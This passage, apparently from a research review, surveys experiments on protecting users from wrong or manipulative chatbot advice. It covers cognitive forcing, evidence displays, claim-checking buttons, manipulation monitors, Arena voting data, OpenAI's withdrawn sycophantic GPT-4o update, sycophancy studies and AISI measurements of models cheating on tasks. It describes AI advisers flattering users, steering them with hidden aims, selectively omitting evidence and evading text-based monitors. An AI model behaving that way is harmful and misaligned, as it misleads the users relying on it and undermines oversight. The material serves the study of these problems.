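The researchers compared seven models, using AI judges as readers, and found that the more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Training on preferences between replies can have a similar effect. Before one small model was trained this way, judges who had been fooled by a wrong answer alone spotted the error in 72% of cases after reading the justification. After the training, they spotted it in 60%. A company that trains its chatbot on which replies people like may therefore unintentionally make the chatbot's mistakes more convincing.

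The only test with human readers was a small one, in which 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They judged 84% of answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one. Justifications probably did not raise accuracy because the students could work out many of the problems themselves. Explanations seem to help most when readers lack a piece of information but would know how to use it.

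Information from outside the original answer helped the AI judges. For mathematics, this was inconsistencies with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions, it was the results of an external fact-check. Rewording the justifications did not help, and neither did having the model express its confidence more accurately. Zhu and colleagues did not test a rival adviser as the source of the outside information. A second chatbot could supply it by showing the man which sentence of the guideline the first had left out, but he would still need to open the guideline to see which chatbot had quoted it correctly.

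## Experiments on designs that protect users from wrong advice

Few users will open a guideline to settle a disagreement between two chatbots. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that make consultations safer for people who don't check, or that make checking easier. Some of these designs need the adviser's cooperation. For example, a dishonest chatbot that has to list the evidence against its own recommendation will choose weak evidence. The user, the interface or an outside company can run other designs without the adviser's cooperation.

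| Design | Who has to run it | Adviser in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first, or waiting for the advice | User or interface | Made honest errors |
| Evidence for and against each option | Adviser | Made honest errors |
| Admitting possible bias | Adviser | Made honest errors |
| Reasons for or against the advice, depending on the user's trust | Adviser | Made honest errors |
| Combining independent human and AI answers | User or organisation | Made honest errors |
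| Buttons for checking claims | Interface or outside company | Gave planted false claims |
| Warnings from a separate monitor | Outside company | Steered users deliberately |
| Warnings drawn from the adviser's own plan | Anyone who can read the plan | Steered users deliberately |

### Answering first or waiting

Designs that delay the AI's advice are meant to give people time to form their own answer and compare it with the AI's, instead of just accepting the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several of these "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to wait, ask for them or commit to an answer first. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

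| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse with its help than without it. Accuracy across all questions hardly changed, and forcing seems to have made people less likely to follow correct advice too. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw its advice at once.

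Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design most tended to do worst when its AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't about equally in choosing the ingredient. But the share who also chose the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy thinking hard and only from 3% to 6% among the others, a rise that could be due to chance.

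Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

Users can write down their own answer before consulting either chatbot, and no adviser can prevent this. But that answer may be only a guess, which the chatbots can then argue against. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, every participant answered before talking to the assistant, and it still talked many of them out of correct answers. The experiments had no group that skipped the first answer, so they don't measure how much answering first helped. They do show that it is not enough to protect users from an adviser that argues well for something false.

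### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed that AI systems should stop recommending answers. Under this proposal, called evaluative AI, the system helps rule out unlikely options and then gives evidence for and against whichever option the user wants to examine. The man would see the arguments for and against taking the painkiller and would have to weigh them himself.

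*From Evidence to Decision* (Le et al., 2024) tested three designs on 302 people, who judged from a few facts about a house whether its price was low, medium or high. The AI's prediction was wrong for six of the 12 houses. One group saw the prediction with an explanation, a second saw only the explanation, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price range.

| | Prediction and explanation | Explanation only | Evidence on every option |
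|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time, in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing evidence on every option cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by about 7, without taking users more time. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then picked the right price range. If the AI is wrong on a share w of questions, the design gains 21w points of accuracy and loses 7(1 − w), so it improves accuracy overall only when w is more than a quarter. With three price ranges, some of those people would have picked the other wrong one, so the true threshold is higher. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, which favored the design.

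Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, used an AI that was right for 15 of 20 cases and found no benefit. The 375 participants, all in Germany, estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy, which the study measured with the Brier score:

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the participant's estimate for person i, and oᵢ is 1 if that person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.200 without help, 0.173 with only a recommendation and 0.230 when they could open the evidence for and against, though these differences could be due to chance. They took about 52 seconds per person when they could open the evidence and 41 seconds without help.

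People had to click to see the evidence in this experiment, and only 57 of the 91 who had that option opened both sides for all four cases. Most of those who opened both did so within a few seconds, which suggests they were not weighing one side before looking at the other. Kornowicz wonders whether the bonus, though fairly large, was too small to make the effort worthwhile. In the house-price experiment, some of the evidence was visible from the start, which may be another reason for the different result.

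A dishonest adviser could easily imitate evaluative AI, because the design lets the adviser choose which evidence the user sees. Le and colleagues came across this problem by accident in a follow-up experiment, in which 95 people explained their choices. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the price was high. An adviser selling a product could mislead users in the same way by leaving out a few facts. It would never have to recommend the product, and users might believe they had reached the conclusion entirely on their own. A rival adviser with an interest in finding the missing facts would be a safer source of evidence for the other side. This is the reasoning behind debate.

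### Advisers that question themselves

An adviser can also warn users about its weaknesses. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, compared three kinds of warning with a plain explanation. In one version the AI disclosed its confidence and abilities, in another how it reached its decisions, and in a third possible biases in its data or method. The 160 participants estimated the calories in 15 dishes, 11 of which the AI got right. After guessing, they saw the AI's guess, said whether they thought the AI could do better than they could, and chose between the two guesses.

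The researchers called a participant's trust appropriate when they both believed in and chose whichever guess was closer to the truth. Trust was appropriate in 55% of rounds when the AI admitted possible bias and in 42% with the plain explanation. The other two versions, at 43% and 41%, were no real improvement on the plain explanation.

The admission of possible bias affected decisions much less than it affected trust. Participants chose the better guess in 75% of rounds with the plain explanation and 77% with the admission. These totals include rounds in which participants chose the better guess despite saying they trusted the other one more, which fell from 33% with the plain explanation to 22% with the admission. The admission mostly brought people's stated beliefs into line with choices they would have made anyway. Participants also trusted the AI slightly more often when it was the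 worse of the two, in 9% of rounds compared with 5%.

A dishonest adviser could exploit this design by admitting that its data include few Burmese dishes, or few patients over 80, while saying nothing about its owner's interest in sales. Frankness about confidence and abilities also helped users' trust grow and recover after errors, but did not make that trust more appropriate. A company could get the same benefit by faking this frankness, although nobody has tested that.

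*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested an AI that argued against itself only when users trusted it highly. Members of the general public answered 30 science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings predicted mistakes on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

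If a user's trust was below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. If it was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. An earlier experiment by Si and colleagues found that such counter-explanations reduce overreliance compared with explanations that only support the AI's answer. Across three set-ups, the counter-explanations cut overreliance by 10–23% when trust was high, and the supporting explanations cut underreliance by 13–31% when trust was low. Both helped less when the AI gave them every time it disagreed with the user. In one set-up, people who always got counter-explanations did worse when their trust was high than people who never got any.

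A ten-second pause after the advice, with a request to consider it carefully, also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A ten-second wait before the advice, while the AI was supposedly "thinking", had little effect on people with low trust. Each group had only 30 members of the public or 20 doctors, and the AI's errors were random.

Outside the laboratory, this design is hard to apply even with an honest adviser, because users seldom learn the right answer and don't report their trust after every question. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust from users' behaviour, their predictions were especially poor when trust was very high or very low, which is when the design needs them. They also warn that companies could use such predictions to manipulate people. A dishonest adviser would add supporting arguments whenever trust fell but leave out the counter-arguments when trust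 was high, and the user would have no way of noticing the omission.

### Keeping the human and AI answers apart

Persuasion matters less if nobody reads the AI's arguments. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers estimated how well this would work by combining answers from ten existing data sets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and news headlines.

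The method was right more often than people who received AI advice in all ten data sets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose they err independently on two-option questions. The method's accuracy is then

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers questions on which the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers those on which the two people outvote a wrong AI, and the third covers those on which the AI and the second person outvote the first. With h at 0.7 and a at 0.8, the total is about 83%. In the data, people who received advice directly switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, they would score about 75%. The real advantage was smaller than this gap because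 people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time.

The gain came entirely from cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than giving people advice. A dishonest AI could reverse that result, because people in these data sets resisted wrong advice from systems that were not trying to persuade them. Suppose an AI votes alongside two people and is wrong on every question, while each person is independently right 70% of the time. The majority is right only when both people are, which happens on 49% of questions. If the same AI instead advised one of them and talked her out of 30% of her right answers, she would also score 49%. An AI that talked her out of more than 30% would therefore do more harm as an adviser than as a silent voter.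 Without feedback, the assistants of Jones and colleagues were that persuasive.

The method's main drawback is that it needed a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the data set. Weaker decision-makers gained the most, improving by 8 points over AI advice, while the strongest improved by about 2. The method also needs people who know something about the subject. Participants asked to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones were right only 51% of the time unaided, and in three comparisons they did better with explained AI advice than the method did.

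The man could write down his answer, look only at whether a chatbot said yes or no, and ask a pharmacist if the two answers differed. This would spare the pharmacist some questions. But if he and the chatbot were both wrong, he would never ask, and if he can easily reach a pharmacist, he might as well ask the pharmacist first. The design makes more sense for a hospital with many cases and few specialists.

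### Buttons for checking claims

Users can check an answer by opening its sources, but people in the study that Warren and colleagues cite mostly left the links unopened. Users might be more likely to click a single button that checks the answer for them. *Chat but Verify*, by Mengqi Liao and Sundar, tested such a button on 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and the chatbot gave a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong. Others could click a button to learn whether evidence supported the answer, and others had to click it before going on. A control group had neither the icon nor the button.

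*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State University's account of the experiment, reports that nearly half of those who could choose whether to check the claim did so. People who checked were less likely to accept the false claim, and trust in the chatbot fell only among those who clicked. The warning icon did not work on its own. When the button was optional, some of the difference between people who clicked and people who didn't may reflect how sceptical they already were. The compulsory button avoids this problem. Participants also found false information more credible when the chatbot wrote in a more conversational style.

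The researchers planted these falsehoods, so this is a harder test than one with honest errors. But the chatbot never defended its claim after a check, whereas a commercial adviser might. The button protects users only if someone other than the adviser's owner runs it, because a dishonest company could make it confirm whatever its chatbot wrote. More than half of the users did not press the optional button, even for advice about their health.

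Another check that needs no cooperation is to ask a chatbot the same question several times. Inconsistent answers helped the AI judges in the study by Zhu and colleagues, and they might reveal that a chatbot is guessing about the painkiller. But a chatbot trained by its owner to favour the painkiller would probably give the same answer every time, so its consistency would be misleading.

### Warnings during the conversation

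Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a monitor that could interrupt a manipulative chatbot. Their 150 participants, in five groups of 30, planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with the chatbot's help. At ten fixed points, the chatbot tried to influence them, for example by flattering them, favouring one brand, claiming to have human memories or introducing a topic they hadn't raised. The monitor, a separate AI model, read every message. For two of the groups, it controlled a cartoon dog that barked when it detected one of these tactics, named the tactic and asked the user to reconsider.

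| | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No protection | 72% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 54% |
| Warning that users had to answer in writing | 63% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference. The chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had a lower rating than its neighbour, which participants could check through a link. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best because it forces people to think. It had no clear effect, but the groups were so small that it may not be worse than the dismissable warning. The compulsory reply made people answer a barking dog several times in one conversation, so they may have written anything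 to make it go away.

Participants in all groups could flag messages they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged one. The dismissible warnings changed what people chose without making them report more manipulation. Asking users whether they noticed manipulation would therefore be a poor way to measure whether such a tool protects them.

The monitor needed only the chatbot's text, so a dishonest adviser could not have refused to be monitored, though it could try to avoid detection. The researchers scripted the forms the chatbot's tactics took and gave the monitor matching definitions. Even so, in the group with dismissable warnings, the monitor raised about four false alarms per participant at points where the script called for ordinary help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report how often people followed manipulative suggestions but not how often they turned down good ones. The false alarms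 in the experiment with AI wardens suggest that people could turn down a considerable number of good suggestions.

Subtler manipulation is harder to detect from the text. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked for advice from an AI with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about savings towards high-risk decisions. The AI chose from 17 manipulative tactics, switched between them, and backed off when the user resisted. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they saw a small tag on each manipulative reply, and clicking it highlighted the manipulative phrase and named the tactic and the hidden motive.

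Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale without these warnings and 3.3 points with them. Participants who saw the warnings also had much less faith in the AI's good intentions (3.5 out of 7, against 5.0). Yet about 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% accused the AI of steering them, while many more argued with what it had written.

The warnings were accurate because they displayed the AI's own plan, a tactic and a motive that the researchers had it choose before each reply. They had first tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, but two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels barely matched theirs. A dishonest company would not publish its chatbot's plan, so an outside monitor would need the company to grant access or a law to compel it. Otherwise, the monitor would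 have to rely on the text and would probably miss the most skilful manipulation.

Every participant in the experiment had a manipulative adviser, so the experiment doesn't show how the same warnings would affect users of an honest one. After the researchers explained the deception, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. Those who had seen the warnings lost more of their belief that such assistants act in users' interests. Some of the lost trust would be in honest chatbots. A monitor is also an AI adviser, and the man could not check its accuracy any more than he could check a chatbot's. If one of the two chatbot companies supplied the monitor, it could be quicker to issue warnings about the other company's chatbot.

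## What users choose in deployed systems and what they say they want

Most people who consult a chatbot have no monitor to warn them, and nobody tells them afterwards whether its answer was right. They show which answers they like by voting, rating replies and coming back. Much of the public data on these preferences comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, where anyone can ask a question and get answers from two anonymous AI models. The user votes for one answer, declares a tie or rejects both, and then learns which models wrote them. Arena uses the votes to produce a public ranking of the models.

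Like the man with the bad back, an Arena voter gets two rival answers to his own question. Because the models are anonymous, brand can't influence the vote. But voters don't have to act on the answer they choose, and Arena has no measure of which answer was right. Since people's ratings of advisers can differ widely from their behaviour, votes are better evidence of what people like than of what they would rely on.

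### Accuracy and apparent confidence

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 Arena contests from 2024 and 2025. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much accuracy, length, formatting and other features contributed to users' choices. Accuracy mattered most, although users differed widely in how much weight they gave it. This is encouraging evidence that users respond to the truth, but it relies on the AI judge's scores. When the researchers sorted answers into low, medium and high accuracy, a second AI judge agreed with the first on about 81% of them. If the same things mislead both judges and users, the estimate exaggerates how well users recognise accuracy.

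*Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly Arena voters favor various traits in answers. A positive score means voters tend to prefer the answer with more of the trait.

| Trait of the answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
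| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Here accuracy ranks below formatting and length. The two studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, but it remains unclear how much accuracy matters. The penalty for admitting uncertainty is small, but honest advisers face it whenever the evidence is uncertain. Similarly, the less confident human advisers in Radzevick and Moore's experiment sold less advice.

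Users can reward accuracy only if they notice errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a check of 50 cases that found 12 responses making factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until they caught it making something up. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how much noticing errors depends on what the user already knows.

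In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict made AI evaluators better, especially at judging accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' judgements. If people had overlooked errors only because they cared more about style, asking them about accuracy separately should have helped. It seems more likely that they couldn't find the errors.

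### Length, formatting and tone

Users tend to vote for longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's reply with another model's. A reply 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. In *RSI Arena* (2026), voters picked a winner between two answers of unequal length 999 times and chose the longer one 72% of the time.

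These figures don't prove that people prefer longer answers, because longer answers may also be correct more often. If voters cared only about correctness, and the longer answer was the correct one in 72 of 100 pairs, it would win 72 votes.

Arena's researchers try to separate the two with a method called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β, chosen so that the strengths fit the votes as well as possible. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

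P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γd))

Here d is the standardised difference between two answers in a feature such as length, and γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The length difference is measured relative to the answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

For length, γ was about 0.25, roughly eight times the figure for lists and more than ten times that for bold text. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was longer by one unit of d would win 56% of the time. If model A beats model B 60% of the time with answers that are usually one unit longer, the formula predicts that it would win only about 54% of the time with answers of equal length. When LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini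 from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The corrected ranking is not necessarily a better guide to quality. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, the French government's equivalent of Arena. They estimated the effects of formatting, length and language together. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8% for length and 17% for vocabulary variety. These advantages are small. With 11% higher odds, an answer in an otherwise even contest would win 52.6% of the time. Even so, correcting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

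The corrected ranking did not clearly agree better with outside tests of the models' capabilities. If style only biased votes, correcting for it should have brought the ranking closer to those tests. But a longer answer may be more complete, in which case correcting for length unfairly lowers its score. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings. LMSYS similarly notes that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. Observed votes alone can't show whether style biases voters or accompanies better answers. An experimenter could find out by showing voters longer and shorter versions of the same answer at random, and LMSYS planned trials of this kind.

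The effect of bold text was much smaller when users voted after several turns of conversation. Longer conversations may make users pay more attention to what a chatbot writes, or more attentive users may be the ones who choose to continue. Some voters may hardly read the answers. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French platform's data, warns that some may judge by length, tone or formatting. It also suggests that faster replies may seem more reliable, but Scale AI found that its users tended to prefer slower ones. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign that the model is thinking harder.

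Arena users also tend to vote for enthusiastic answers. In a 2025 analysis, Arena had an AI classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that people trusted wrong answers most when the tone was neutral. However, some Arena users ask for jokes or insults, and a lively tone is part of doing those tasks well. People may also enjoy a cheerful answer more without believing it more.

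### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations should be harder to fake than tone, because anyone can open the source and check. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes for *Search Arena* on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. In about 800 conversations, an AI system compared each claim with the page cited for it and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

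Answers with more supporting citations won more votes (coefficient 0.29), and so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). The researchers used the same kind of model as for style control, so the coefficients can be read in a similar way. One more unit of either kind of citation would raise an answer's win rate in an even contest from 50% to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

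Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. Voters could not have spotted the irrelevant ones without opening the links, and many would have been hard to spot even then, because the pages covered related subjects or differed subtly from the claim. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. Answers with more citations may also have contained more useful information, so people could have voted for the information rather than the links.

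Another test in the same paper suggests that information matters even without visible sources. The researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's ordinary section both with and without web search, and hid the citations. Overall, the two versions won about equally often (143 votes with search and 156 without), but users significantly preferred the version with search when they wanted to look up a fact. Length also had less than half as much effect on votes for these questions as it did across all questions in *Search Arena*. People asking for a fact seem somewhat more attentive to substance than votes across all questions would suggest.

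Adding links may still be an easy way for a company to win votes. Fradkin and colleagues estimated individual users' tastes from the Arena data and told Gemini 2.5 Pro to write answers that suited those tastes. They predict that these answers would beat the model's standard ones 68% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the improvement over a newly generated standard answer.

They also simulated a service that picks the answer each user would like best from those of ten models. Users would prefer its choices to Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers 65% of the time, although the chosen models averaged 63 on an index of test scores, compared with 70 for Gemini. The index covers subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that these answers were less accurate. But a company that selected answers this way could please its users more while giving them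 less capable models.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies also train models on users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

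During this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that the model was misbehaving and had changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version.

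An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to the company's focus on short-term feedback. The timing of feedback matters because users' first reactions favoured the update, but user feedback was also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw it. Milder sycophancy might not have drawn enough complaints to be noticed. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on users' ratings, so its account can't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal.

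### Flattery, trust and the wish to return

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments to test whether people prefer sycophantic AI. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Even when the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

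The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The table compares average ratings after sycophantic and critical replies in one of the imagined-dispute experiments and in the live conversations.

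| Change with the sycophantic AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Participants preferred the AI that made them less willing to apologise and considered it more moral. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism from an AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

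The experiments are less decisive about honesty. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical AI in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Condemning every user is no more honest than praising every user, and the researchers had deliberately asked participants for ambiguous conflicts. People might have liked a frank and balanced adviser better than either. The imagined disputes offer a fairer comparison, because there the criticism matched the forum's verdict. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test a neutral AI, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

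Each participant also encountered only one AI and said whether they would use it again, which is weaker evidence than whether they came back. In the live conversations, the 13% increase is about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. A user choosing between two chatbots every day might act on a difference of that size or never notice it.

### What people say about the advice

Many participants called the sycophantic AI "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who talked to it mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the critical AI. They did not say that they liked it because it agreed with them. People may therefore sincerely want an honest adviser and still choose a flatterer because they mistake its agreement for impartial judgement. A survey asking whether they valued honesty would not detect this, since someone who preferred the sycophantic AI could truthfully say yes.

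People's stated trust in a source of advice can also be a poor guide to how much it influences them. In one of the experiments, participants who believed a person had written the flattering reply trusted it more and rated it higher than those who believed an AI had, but the reply changed both groups' judgement of the dispute equally. Similarly, in the study by Landes and colleagues, the philosopher's better reputation brought no extra influence.

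Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI, and another in which nearly a third of American teenagers had used AI instead of people for serious conversations. These surveys don't measure whether people would choose an accurate answer over a well-explained or agreeable one.

### Differences in honesty that users rarely see

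A user who did want the most honest chatbot would have difficulty finding it. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to measure how often AI models cheat on assigned tasks. The monitor read each model's full reasoning and actions, and counted a model as cheating when it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly forbade. The researchers had not told any model to cheat, and they treat their figures as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

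Cheating on a task differs from giving dishonest advice. A model might break the rules to finish a programming job but tell a user the truth about a painkiller, or it might never cheat but flatter the user. Users also often see only the finished work, whereas testers can examine everything a model does. Rival models could therefore differ in how often they cheat without this affecting which one people prefer.

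Even with a reliable ranking of models by accuracy, users would know little about the accuracy of a particular answer. Among the 20 models that appeared most often in the Arena data, Fradkin and colleagues found average accuracy scores between 6.5 and 8.8 out of 10. Differences between models' averages explained only 9% of the variation in scores, and the rest was between answers from the same model. Much of the variation within models probably reflects how difficult the questions were, but a user who chose the best model would still often get a bad answer.

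### Habit, brand and attention

Users may choose a chatbot for reasons other than its honesty or persuasiveness. Price matters to some, and others use whatever their employer or phone provides. Arena's votes can't measure the influence of a brand because users vote without seeing the models' names.

Use and preference can differ, as they did in Scale AI's application. Its users can change models at any time, and after each comparison the application reveals the models' names and encourages the user to switch to the winner. Yet GPT-4.1 was by far the most used model, even though GPT-5 Chat ranked first and GPT-4.1 tied for third. This could be due to habit, or to people having had more time to start using the older model.

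Habit and defaults may determine which chatbot people consult but not whether they follow its advice. If someone always uses the chatbot that came with their phone, a rival's honesty can't help them, but their own chatbot's persuasiveness still matters. Familiarity may even make them easier to mislead. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more or were more familiar with them were less likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, though trust helped them when it was right.

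Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, raises a broader objection to applying the laboratory results to everyday life. The best evidence that AI can persuade comes from experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot, but Simon considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion in political campaigns costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The AI itself costs very little, but the estimate includes the price of reaching people.

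Data from the voting sites suggest that long conversations are uncommon. Only about 11% of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed came after more than one user message, and 22% of conversations in *Search Arena* had more than one turn. People who visit a site to compare models may leave sooner than people with a problem to solve, so these figures probably underestimate how long ordinary users talk.

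Simon's objection applies less to advice than to political campaigning. A campaign has to find voters and interest them in its message, whereas the man with the bad back went to the chatbot himself for an answer. He may read only one reply, but it can contain a dozen claims about kidneys, and he intends to act on it.
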